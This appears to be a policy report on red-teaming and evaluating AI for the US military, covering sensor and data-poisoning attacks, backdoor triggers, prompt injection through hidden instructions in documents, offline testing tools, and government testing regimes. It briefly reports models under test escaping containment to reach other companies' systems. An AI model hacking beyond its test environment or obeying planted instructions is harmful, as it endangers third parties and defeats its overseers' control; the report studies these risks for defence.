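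Bastian made a similar point in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, saying that companies were making progress with red-teaming for language models and other generative AI, but were "not focused on classic machine learning" in battlefield systems. He has an interest in describing a gap that his programme would fill. The contractors he hired are also companies, so his remark is best read as describing commercial products.

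### What vendors document

Vendors' public claims mostly fit Bastian's description. In *The next innovation in AI for defense*, Schulman (2025) makes a sales pitch to the Pentagon on behalf of Lasso Security, an AI security vendor. He begins with a missile attack in which operators have only minutes to decide whether to intercept. He proposes having AI agents attack a system continuously and adjust its defences. But his technical argument is about generative AI, prompts and language models, and he doesn't explain how the agents would test the radar or infrared sensors that detect the missile.

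CalypsoAI is the clearest exception. It tried to adapt its product to military sensors by working on synthetic aperture radar and offering to test drone imagery in bad weather. Its customers supplied stored images. Tests on these could show how a model copes with blurred or unusual pictures, but not whether a real object would produce the same picture from a moving aircraft. CalypsoAI has not published a field result for either kind of imagery.

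Other companies have relevant experience but sell something different. ResilienX monitors models in uncrewed aircraft during use. Scale AI labels infrared and radar imagery, which requires knowledge of the sensors but doesn't involve attacking a model. None of the commercial security firms is confirmed to support radio-frequency models, which identify radio signals.

A buyer could clear up much of this by asking a vendor for one complete example. It would need to include the sensor, the object or signal the testers used, the distances, the weather, the frame-by-frame results and what happened to the mission. A vendor that has only tested digital images could still be useful early in development, when an office wants to reject a weak model before paying for a field trial.

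Governments ran at least one field trial of this sort before SABER. In late 2023, Australian scientists simulated attacks on British and American robotic ground vehicles at a training area in South Australia. Cooper (2024) reports in *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* that the attacks involved electronic warfare, electro-optical systems and navigation. A Pentagon official called the trial "rigorous red teaming", but Cooper gives no success rates and names no commercial tester.

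The trial seems to contradict Bastian, who told bidders more than a year later that operational AI red-teaming did not exist. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since SABER excludes attacks such as jamming a vehicle's navigation signal, which can stop the vehicle without exploiting any weakness in its AI. Unlike the trial, SABER is supposed to produce tools and procedures that other red teams can reuse. DARPA names the Pentagon's operational test office and US Cyber Command among the intended recipients.

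### Protections that work with any sensor

Ordinary security tools can still protect a perception model, because many attacks don't depend on the sensor. Bastian identifies eight ways to attack a drone's AI:

1. Change the surroundings so that the drone collects misleading training data.
2. Interfere with a sensor.
3. Corrupt the data on its way from the sensor.
4. Break into a database and poison the training data.
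5. Tamper with the model.
6. Degrade the data that reaches the model during a mission.
7. Question the model to extract information about it or its training data.
8. Place a patch or a backdoor's trigger in the scene.

Access controls can help keep intruders away from the database and the model, whether the data comes from a camera or a radar. File scanning and digital signatures don't depend on the sensor either. These protections are available now, while SABER's contracts run until January 2028.

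They may also stop attacks that a field test would miss. DARPA gives the example of an attacker who breaks into a data store and poisons a model so that it works well on test ranges but badly in one particular environment. A red team that tested the vehicle only on a range could miss the poisoning. Better control over access to the data store might prevent the attack, and a record of changes to the data might expose it.

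It therefore makes sense for a military office with little money to secure the files and databases first. But an enemy can carry out some of the other attacks without breaking into anything. The model's own camera records a decoy in a field or a patch on a truck as part of the scene. To find out whether such an attack works, testers have to build the object and put it in front of the sensor at realistic distances and in realistic weather.

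## Running commercial testing tools on classified networks

Many commercial AI testing tools run in the vendor's cloud and connect to the customer's model over the internet, so they can't reach a model on a secret network. To test one, either the vendor has to offer the tool from a cloud approved for secret data, or the customer has to install it on its own machines.

### What has to happen before a test

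Suppose the Army office from the convoy example moves its logistics chatbot to a secret network and wants to attack it there with a commercial tool. It would need most of the following:

| Requirement | What it means | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud authorization, if the tool stays in a cloud | Approval for the vendor's cloud to hold data of a given sensitivity | Defense Information Systems Agency |
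| Local installation, if it doesn't | The tool runs on the office's own machines | The office and whoever runs the network |
| Authorization to operate | Formal acceptance of the security risk of running the tool on a government network | The official responsible for that network or system |
| Facility clearance | Permission for a company to have access to classified information | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) |
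| Staff clearances | The same permission for each person | Usually DCSA |
| Transfer procedure | A way to bring updates in and take results out | The network's security staff |

The department assigns cloud services an impact level based on how sensitive their data is. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data, and level 6 covers classified data up to secret, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms*. To reach level 5, a vendor has to meet the strictest standard of FedRAMP, the government-wide security programme for cloud services, and extra Defense Department controls. A product approved only for level 5 still couldn't test the Army's secret-level chatbot.

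A local installation avoids the cloud authorization but still needs an authorization to operate, and sometimes more than one. Courtney reports that an AI product the Army has authorized for its main office network needs a separate assessment before soldiers can use it on disconnected devices in the field. The same presumably applies to a testing tool.

DCSA grants a facility clearance only if a company has a legitimate need for classified information. It also reviews the company's ownership, structure, senior managers and foreign influence, according to Mondaq's *New DIU Program Creates Pathway For Nontraditional Contractors To Obtain Facility Clearances* (2026). Normally a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company for specific work. A young red-teaming firm may need classified threat information to show that its attacks are realistic, but it can't see that information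 until it has classified work. Large contractors that already have clearances don't face this problem.

Clearance requirements restrict expert-led red-teaming more than they restrict testing software. If Army staff run the software, the vendor's employees may never see anything classified, but a hired expert who reads the chatbot's replies will. Test results can also be classified, such as a reply that reveals a convoy's route, so someone has to review the test records before any of them go back to the vendor.

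### Which authorizations the vendors have

Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that models from OpenAI, Google and others already operate on classified networks at impact levels 6 and 7, the second presumably for top-secret data. It is unconfirmed whether the testing products of HiddenLayer, Scale AI, Palo Alto Networks or F5 are authorized at either level.

Products can appear on official lists without being authorized for use. In May 2025, the DoD Cyber Exchange, a Defense Department website, listed CrowdStrike's Falcon security platform with a provisional authorization at level 5. It also listed Databricks, a data platform, at level 5, but with the label "Not Authorized for Operational Use". The FedRAMP marketplace has similar entries, such as Cyera for Government, which was listed with zero authorizations in May 2026.

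HiddenLayer (2025) announced that its platform was available in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) marketplace for US intelligence agencies. Like the Tradewinds listing, this makes the product easier to buy but doesn't authorize anyone to run it.

Scale AI sells several products, so an authorization for one wouldn't necessarily cover another. An office might have the Donovan decision-support system on a secret network but no authorized copy of Scale's evaluation tools. A buyer could check what any vendor is authorized to run by asking for the authorization document, which should identify the product, the network or impact level, the conditions and the expiry date.

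Vendors may soon find it easier to get classified computing space. In June, AWS launched a Secret Cloud for companies' classified work (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). No AI testing firm is confirmed to use it.

### HiddenLayer's offline product

HiddenLayer sells a version of its platform for air-gapped networks, which are physically or logically disconnected from outside networks. In January 2026, HiddenLayer called it the first product designed to protect AI in fully classified, disconnected environments, and listed "testing" among its functions.

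According to HiddenLayer's *Airgap Release Notes*, the first release contained only Model Scanner and AIDR, which monitors messages to and from a language model. The notes don't mention the company's automated red-teaming product, so the Army office could use this release to scan its model's file and monitor the chatbot in use, but not to run HiddenLayer's simulated attacks. The company may have added that product since.

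HiddenLayer's *Airgap Installation* shows how much of the work falls to the customer:

1. Someone downloads the platform on a connected machine and transfers the file to the isolated network.
2. Staff install it on Linux and connect it to a database and other supporting services, which the customer has to provide. If they leave those settings blank, the platform runs in a "Sandbox Mode" that is only for trials.
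3. They transfer Model Scanner and AIDR separately, as packaged programs, and store them in the customer's own software registry.
4. They create credentials that let the two products send results to the platform.

In the guide's sample scan, Model Scanner takes about a quarter of a second to check a pickle file. It records the file's hash and the functions the file would call, and finds nothing harmful. The output also has separate counts for files the scanner failed to scan and files it didn't recognize, so an unreadable file shouldn't look like a pass.

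AIDR's sample settings are more permissive than a military office might expect. When AIDR detects a possible prompt injection, it raises an alert but lets the message through unless the customer changes the setting to "block".

HiddenLayer recommends the cloud version to anyone who can use it, and warns that the offline platform will lag behind and that some features will never work without the internet. However, HiddenLayer's *Airgap Getting Started* states that the offline Model Scanner and AIDR have the same functions as the online versions. The missing features may be in other parts of the platform, in which case both statements can be true.

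An offline scanner can fall out of date even if it has the same functions as the online version. HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Release Notes* list new detections for safetensors files, released on September 30, 2025. The sample scan in the offline guide has the same version number as that release, so the first offline customers probably got those detections. They get later updates only when someone brings a new copy onto the network.

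SentinelOne, a competitor of HiddenLayer, has also introduced AI security for air-gapped networks, according to ExecutiveBiz's *SentinelOne Launches AI Security for Air-Gapped Environments*, but its product is for protection rather than red-teaming.

### What an attack tool loses offline

An automated red-teaming tool depends more on its vendor's cloud than a file scanner does. Palo Alto Networks (2025) offers three kinds of test in its Prisma AIRS product. The first uses the company's library of attacks, the second uses a language model that adapts its attacks, and the third uses prompts that the customer uploads. The third would be the easiest to run on an isolated network. The first would need a local copy of the attack library, and the second would need a local copy of the attacking model.

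The library would also start going out of date as soon as someone copied it. HiddenLayer's *Simulate Attacks on Your AI* argues that jailbreaks and other attacks evolve faster than a customer's own staff can follow. This is a sales pitch for continuous testing, but it is also a good reason to worry about a library that is six months old.

In Strands Agents' *Red teaming quickstart*, the attackers and judges all use Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud by default, so a tester on an isolated network would have to replace Claude with local models. According to the guide, the default model also sometimes refuses to play the attacker, which shows up as an error. If 40 of 100 planned attacks end in errors and six succeed, the success rate among the 60 that ran is 10%, but a tester who counted the errors as failed attacks would report 6%.

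A setup in Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment* looks better suited to isolated networks. It runs Garak on the customer's own computers, and the customer supplies the address of the model that judges the replies. The office then needs enough computing power on the secret network to run both that model and the chatbot.

Using a different judge also makes the scores hard to compare. Suppose the vendor's cloud judge, like the one in the earlier example, reports a failure rate of 2.9% when the true rate is 1%. A weaker local judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of safe replies would report about 5.8%. The unchanged chatbot would appear twice as vulnerable on the secret network.

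Isolation also cuts off information about new attacks. A vendor can use the attacks it sees on many customers to improve its product, but an offline customer gets those improvements late. The vendor also learns less from offline customers. According to a reseller's brief for the HiddenLayer platform, telemetry (the data a product collects as it runs) stays under the customer's control. This protects secrets, but it prevents HiddenLayer from learning from an attack on a military network unless the customer reports it.

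If the chatbot uses a publicly available commercial model, the office could avoid some of these losses by splitting the test. The vendor could attack the public version from its cloud, using its newest library and best judge. Army staff could then test the parts that exist only on the secret network, such as the stored documents and user permissions. This wouldn't work for a model trained on secret data, and the office would need to confirm that the secret network has the same version of the model.

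### A 30-day deadline and a six-month authorization

Few testing tools could keep up with the 30-day target for new models in Hegseth's January memorandum. In the same document, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, plans to offer leading models to three million military and civilian staff "at all classification levels" through a platform called GenAI.mil, so the target could also apply to secret networks.

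Authorizations to operate take much longer. Courtney says they take three to six months "or longer" in the Army, Navy and Air Force, but cites no source. According to Edwards, Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in the summer that the process can take up to two years. He was probably describing the worst cases, so the two estimates are compatible.

Suppose a company releases a model on day 0 and the department deploys it on day 30. A vendor submits an update of its attack tool for the new model for authorization on day 0. If authorization takes 90 to 180 days, the update arrives 60 to 150 days after the department deploys the model.

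| Time to authorize the update | When the update arrives |
|---|---|
| 15 days | 15 days before the model |
| 45 to 90 days | 15 to 60 days after the model |
| 90 to 180 days | 60 to 150 days after the model |
| Two years | About 700 days after the model |

This example leaves out the time the vendor would need with the new model before it could update the tool. With the longest delays, the developer may release another model before the update arrives, and the tool would always be out of date.

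The example also assumes that the department can authorize the model within 30 days but needs longer for the tool. If both wait in the same queue, the department misses its 30-day target and the time between the two authorizations shrinks. Courtney thinks existing processes can't meet the target, but he suggests that GenAI.mil could help if officials authorized the platform once instead of each model separately.

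Officials could likewise authorize a testing tool once and let staff add new attack prompts as data, without a new review each time. This would be easiest for a plain list of prompts. A new attacking model or a change to the tool's code would carry more risk and might still need a full review.

Skipping the test to meet the deadline could also slow adoption. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* argues that operators learn not to trust a model when nobody has worked out how it fails, and then avoid using it.

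### Attempts to speed up approval

Reciprocity would let one part of the department rely on another's authorization instead of repeating the authorization work. Hegseth told the CDAO in January to pursue this with the department's chief information officer. Courtney proposes a 15-day review for moderately risky AI that another service has already certified. If testing tools qualified for this review, their updates could arrive before the model, as in the first row of the table. Courtney expects the services to resist because they want to keep control of their own certifications.

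On October 27, more than nine months after Hegseth's order, Under Secretary Emil Michael asked an advisory board to study whether a common or reciprocal authorization is feasible for commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. The study can take up to 12 months.

The Barrier Removal Board, the monthly panel that Hegseth ordered in January, could waive some authorization steps to bring in a testing tool sooner. Courtney criticizes the board for dealing with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused a delay. The number of waivers it has granted is unconfirmed.

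The CDAO is also trying out AI agents that fill in authorization paperwork. They could save staff a lot of typing, but an official still has to decide whether to accept the risk.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) has the most specific targets. It launched its Bridge Program in August and promised to halve cyber authorization times within a year, according to MeriTalk's *DIU Launches Bridge Program to Speed Commercial Tech Adoption*. Halving Courtney's three to six months would leave about 45 to 90 days, so the tool update would still arrive after the model. The programme also plans shared classified workplaces across the country, which would help start-ups that have a clearance but no secure building. For now, the programme serves only companies that already work with DIU.

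In September, DIU announced a plan to sponsor companies for facility clearances before they have any classified work. DCSA will still decide whether a company qualifies, and DIU will then hold the clearance on the company's behalf for more than a year (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). A DCSA official said the agency had already made clearances for companies of this kind five to six times faster, partly by doing several checks at once, but he didn't say how long they took before.

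The plan became a 36-month pilot called CLASS ACT, which opened on September 24. Holland & Knight's *The Pentagon's New Program To Help Companies Obtain A Facility Security Clearance* (2026) sets out the main conditions for technology companies. An applicant needs:

- no facility clearance, now or in the past
- at least $10 million in equity funding and $2 million in annual revenue
- a product that someone has tested in an operational environment
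- recent national security work, such as a small-business research award, or a government test that collected performance data
- no funding from adversary countries

HiddenLayer would probably meet the funding and past-work conditions, although it is unconfirmed whether it has ever held a clearance. But the first round was for companies that make sensors and weapons to counter uncrewed vehicles at sea, so AI testing firms would have to wait for a round that covers their work. DIU expects to announce more topics during the pilot. DIU's *Work With Us* listed no open Bridge Program opportunities on October 28, two weeks after the first round closed. It is unconfirmed whether any company has received a clearance through the pilot.

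## Who tests the frontier language models bought for national security

Several other organizations have usually handled a language model before a commercial tool tests it on a classified network. This is especially true of frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. AI companies build them for millions of ordinary customers, and the Defense Department buys them more or less finished.

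OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which came out in the summer of 2026, is a useful example. OpenAI is on the Pentagon's list of suppliers for classified use, and its models already operate on classified networks, though it is unconfirmed whether GPT-5.6 is on one of those networks or on GenAI.mil. A model on this path could meet six testers:

| Tester | What it looks for | Access | Power to stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
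| The developer | Whatever it chooses | Complete, including the weights | Can delay or cancel the release |
| Outside evaluators the developer pays | What the contract covers | What the developer allows | None, but can warn the developer |
| CAISSI, a testing centre at NIST | National security risks | Early access, under voluntary agreements | None known |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Advanced hacking ability | Up to 30 days of early access, if the developer agrees | None under the June 2026 executive order |
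| CDAO | Fitness for military use | The version the department buys | Can keep it off GenAI.mil |
| Military user | Usefulness and safety in a particular job | The finished system, with its documents and permissions | Can stop using it |

The table's entries for the CDAO and the military user describe what they could do. There is no known public evidence that either has tested GPT-5.6.

### The developer and its paid evaluators

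OpenAI can test GPT-5.6 more thoroughly than anyone else. It can examine early versions that haven't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and it can retrain the model if it finds a problem. But a delay costs it money, so it has a reason to judge its own results generously. It also can't test the secret documents and user permissions that a military office will later connect to the model.

Developers also pay outside firms such as Irregular to look for problems in their models. The developer normally decides how long the firm has for testing, which version of the model it tests and what it may publish. A military buyer isn't a party to that contract, so it may never see the findings. Companies that join the government's new testing scheme may face "more probing questions" about their red-teaming results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial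 Intelligence* (2026). That suggests officials don't routinely see all of those results now.

Outside testing can also go wrong and harm other people. To measure how well a model can hack, an evaluator has to give it hacking tools and something to attack, ideally simulated computers with no route to real ones. In 2026, models under test at Irregular reached the systems of other companies.

The incidents are good evidence that even a specialist evaluator can fail to contain a model. They don't show how often this happens, which would require knowing how many similar tests stayed contained. They also don't show that the same models would attack anyone in ordinary use, when nobody has asked them to hack anything.

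When a military office runs this sort of test on a secret network, the model can't reach the internet but may be able to reach other military systems. Before starting the model, the testers could try to reach those systems from inside the test environment, then block any working connection that isn't needed.

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers complained that the administration's approach was "ad-hoc".

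### CAISSI's agreements

The main civilian tester in the US government is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and took its present name in 2026.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share models for national security testing before public release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let NIST test their major new models before and after release. Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection AI are on the Pentagon's list for classified use but are not among these five companies, though they may have unannounced agreements.

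CAISI tests models early enough for developers to fix problems before release. Officials are not blocking releases, though their reviews could affect when and how a model comes out, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

A military buyer may not be able to read the test results. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about testing. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). The reports are unconfirmed. The centre could still share results privately with the Defense Department, but contractors and outside researchers couldn't check them.

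It was also unclear in the spring which part of government should do the testing. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, disagreed over who should evaluate models. The White House was meanwhile discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local government, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The June executive order favoured the spy agencies, at least for tests of hacking.

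### DualChem

CAISSI can develop tests with private companies. In February 2025, Scale AI announced a joint research and development agreement with the centre. Their first joint product, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, came out in October 2026. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesizing substances. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The questions are ambiguous because the same process could make a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used obviously harmful requests.

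Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. With 600 questions, chance alone could move a score by about four percentage points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little.

The models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they didn't find that pattern.

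DualChem is meant to help measure "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. FedScoop describes no trial in which novices attempted chemistry with and without a model, so the accuracy scores are only indirect evidence of uplift. A novice might find nothing in a model's correct answer that a textbook doesn't offer, but might still get past a difficult step with a partly wrong one.

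Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are good.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could "easily" repeat the work in other fields and give the government a "true governmentwide testing capacity". Scale sells evaluation and other AI services to the government, so it would benefit from that expansion. The first benchmark appeared about 20 months after the two sides announced their agreement, and developers would release several models in that time. Some of those months probably went into setting up the partnership, so later benchmarks could be quicker.

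A military buyer would learn from DualChem how a model handles risky chemistry questions, but not whether it can summarize an intelligence report accurately or resist a hidden instruction in an email.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It gives a large part in testing to the NSA, the Defense Department's code-breaking and electronic spying agency. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with these parts:

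1. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) build classified benchmarks that measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. They set a threshold. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development reaches the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
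5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities.

Developers don't have to take part, and the order doesn't authorize mandatory licences for new models. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

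The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that allowed three days of access would still be within the order. They also end when the trusted partners get the model, which can be well before the public does. GPT-5.6 spent two weeks with a limited group of users before its wider release. If a future model followed the same pattern and its developer allowed the full 30 days, the schedule would look like this:

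| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Government testers get access |
| 30 | Trusted partners get access |
| 44 | Public release |
| 74 | Hegseth's deadline for having the model ready for military use |

If the CDAO could start on day 0, it would have 74 days for its own tests instead of 30. But the order lets developers set conditions on confidentiality and use, so the NSA may not be allowed to share its access. The model may also change before day 44, which would require repeating at least some of the tests.

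The NSA's benchmarks measure only how well a model can hack, not whether it is safe to use. A model that scores below the threshold could still reveal a convoy's route if a document it reads contains instructions to do so, so a low score is no evidence that a model is suitable for GenAI.mil. A model that hacks very well could also be reliable at office work, and military cyber units might want it for its hacking ability.

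NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 5, directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency would need a test for each quality to know whether it had complied.

### The NSA's reach

The NSA can assess a model even if its developer declines to give early access (Breaking Defense, 2026), though it would presumably have to test whatever version it could get, probably after release. Officials may or may not tell the developer the result. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects that the label comes from "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

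"We want access to all the models", the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He said the agency was in extensive discussions with leading developers but didn't name them.

The voluntary programme leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The White House told developers this in August, on the same day National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)). The NSA can download such a model and test it without asking the developer, but only after release, when the developer can no longer recall it. So a military office that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can't assume the programme has covered it.

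A shortage of money and staff could also limit the NSA's reach. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear what resources the agencies will have for technical work such as building the benchmarks. The Service also warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

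### Who checks the NSA's judgment

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside technical experts are involved, so nobody is in a position to catch a mistake.

The order is less clear than this. It says three departments build the benchmarks and "determine the threshold", then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with other officials. The phrase could refer to the threshold, the decision about each model, or both. Other agencies therefore have some influence over the standard, but the director only has to consult them, so the objection mostly holds.

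The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres. These research organizations work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict their outside work. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres would assess models as third parties, and officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, much as in the FedRAMP process for cloud services.

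These centres have an advantage over commercial evaluators because they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They already have secure buildings and staff who know both AI and cybersecurity. The federation admits that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers both manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts.

Those contracts also limit their independence. A centre that depends on the department for much of its work could find it awkward to report that the NSA, which is part of the department, had misjudged a model. The proposal would therefore do more to address technical mistakes and developers' influence than to address pressure from the department. It also wouldn't let the public see the results.

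No public criteria exist for choosing the trusted partners. The federation separately suggests that NIST publish criteria based on what a partner does, so that a company could find out whether it qualifies and challenge an unfair refusal.

The case for keeping some of this secret is strong. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) acknowledges that an adversary that knew the benchmarks could work out which attacks the government can detect. Hickok objects that the order provides for no unclassified summary to Congress and no role for GAO, either of which could allow a check on the process without revealing the benchmark questions.

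In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests publishing the threshold but not the tests. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies knew whether the rules applied to them, but it kept its own methods secret. A threshold for hacking ability would be harder to write than a key length, because it would depend on the test used to measure that ability. But developers would learn more than they can now even from a description in words, such as the ability to break into a certain kind of network without help.

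The administration has published none of this so far. An official said in August that the framework was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). It was still not public on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

### Stopping a release

The government restricted frontier models in 2026, but not through the order's testing scheme. In June it banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). De Mooy, apparently describing the same episode, reports that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. Later that month, after pressure from the administration, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire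 to Licensing* (2026)).

Because of such cases, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Although the order rules out a licence, this fairly describes the pressure on developers, since a company that expects an export ban if it refuses a 30-day review has good reason to accept one.

These restrictions limited who could use the models outside the government. They are not known to have kept any model off a military network for failing a test. The Pentagon can also exclude a supplier for reasons other than a failed test, as its dispute with Anthropic shows.

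### MYSTIC DEPOT

The Defense Department still needs its own tests of whether a model can do military work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the department lacks standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses.

In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, asked companies to propose a shared test system for a project called MYSTIC DEPOT. Companies had until March 24 to respond through a commercial solutions opening, a process that begins with a pitch and can lead to a prototype. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* describes the two products they wanted.

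One was an evaluation harness, the software that connects to a model, gives it tasks, scores its answers and reports the results. It had to work with any company's model, and on unclassified networks, classified clouds and air-gapped machines. The agencies also wanted it to:

- take in new models and test them automatically, then keep monitoring them
- run automated red-teaming, with hostile prompts and other attacks
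- test AI agents as well as models that only answer questions
- simulate a weak or broken network connection, as troops might have in the field
- let experts in the subject review the results

The other product was a method for writing government benchmarks for work at every level from unclassified to top secret. A vendor would start with a mission, identify which abilities matter for it and break each one into tasks small enough to measure. It would then write realistic scenarios and scoring rules, and use openly available models to set a baseline, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. The agencies also wanted benchmarks that were hard to game and could change as models improved.

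The agencies asked for tests of people and AI working together, to find out whether the team did better than either people or AI alone. A good model doesn't guarantee that. Suppose analysts working alone identify 80 of 100 vehicles correctly, a model alone identifies 85, and analysts using the model identify 83. The model has helped the analysts, but the team does worse than the model alone because the analysts overruled it in some cases where it was right. Testing only the model would not show this.

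The system was supposed to give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", as the defence journalist Michael Peck reports. That is hard to ensure, because a company that writes the benchmarks and also sells a model may unintentionally choose tasks that its model does well. Even a neutral company could favour one model by choosing a prompt style that suits it, or a judge that wrongly counts another model's refusals as failures.

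No award notice has come to light, so it is unconfirmed who won or whether the agencies have chosen anyone. Agencies don't always publicize prototype agreements, so one may exist. The March 2026 request, made two months after Hegseth set a 30-day target for new models, suggests that two large parts of the national security government still lacked a shared, vendor-neutral test system that met their needs.

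### The CDAO and the military user

A working harness would be most useful to the CDAO, which has to get new models ready within 30 days. The tests a frontier model must pass before it joins GenAI.mil are unconfirmed. The office has some experience from its medical chatbot pilot, but recruiting that many experts for every new model would be difficult in a month. It could instead work with experts once to build a fixed set of tests, then rerun them for each model, as long as the questions stayed secret.

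Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act required an assessment team by June, and that team is supposed to produce a more consistent method. It would be a natural owner for the MYSTIC DEPOT system, but there is no confirmation that the team exists yet or has any connection with that project.

The Pentagon's operational test office could provide a more independent check. It oversees tests of whether weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions, and it doesn't buy them. But the department cut the office's staff in 2025, leaving fewer people to learn SABER's red-teaming tools or oversee tests of a new kind of system that can change every few weeks.

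That leaves much of the testing to the military user. The Army office with the logistics chatbot may be the first to combine the model with its own convoy schedules, permissions and software. OpenAI, CAISI and the NSA can't have tested that combination if it didn't exist when they tested the model. The office can stop using the chatbot if something goes wrong, but its staff are logistics specialists who may not notice an attack that leaves the answers looking normal.

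They could still run a useful test in an afternoon. They could log in as a driver from another unit and ask for a route that driver shouldn't see, then plant a hidden instruction in a harmless document and ask the chatbot to summarize it. Even if the chatbot didn't reveal the route, a proper red team would need to try many more attacks before the office connected it to real schedules.

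## Conflict-of-interest rules for companies that test military AI

If the Army office hires a red team to test its logistics chatbot, the best-qualified bidder may be a company that helped build the chatbot. Federal rules treat this as an organizational conflict of interest, meaning a contractor's other work or interests could bias its judgment or give it an unfair advantage. The main rules are in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal contracts.

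### The three kinds of conflict

Procurement lawyers divide conflicts of interest into three types: impaired objectivity, biased ground rules and unequal access to information. An older Department of Defense notice traces these types to a 1995 GAO decision involving Aetna Government Health Plans.

A company has impaired objectivity when it has to judge something in which it has a stake. Suppose the company that fine-tuned the Army's chatbot also red-teams it. Because the company chooses the attacks, the number of tries and the judge, it could report a low attack success rate without falsifying anything. Its staff might go easy on their own work without noticing.

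Biased ground rules arise when a company helps write the requirements for a purchase and then competes for it. A vendor of automated tools might advise the Army to require that testers run 10,000 attacks in 24 hours. Its own product could do that easily, but a team of experts that finds more serious flaws with 200 careful attacks would not qualify.

A company has unequal access to information when it learns something on one contract that helps it win another. A company that red-teams chatbots from five suppliers may see their hidden instructions, training data and worst failures. If it also sells a chatbot, it could design its next bid around its rivals' weaknesses.

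### Which rules are in force

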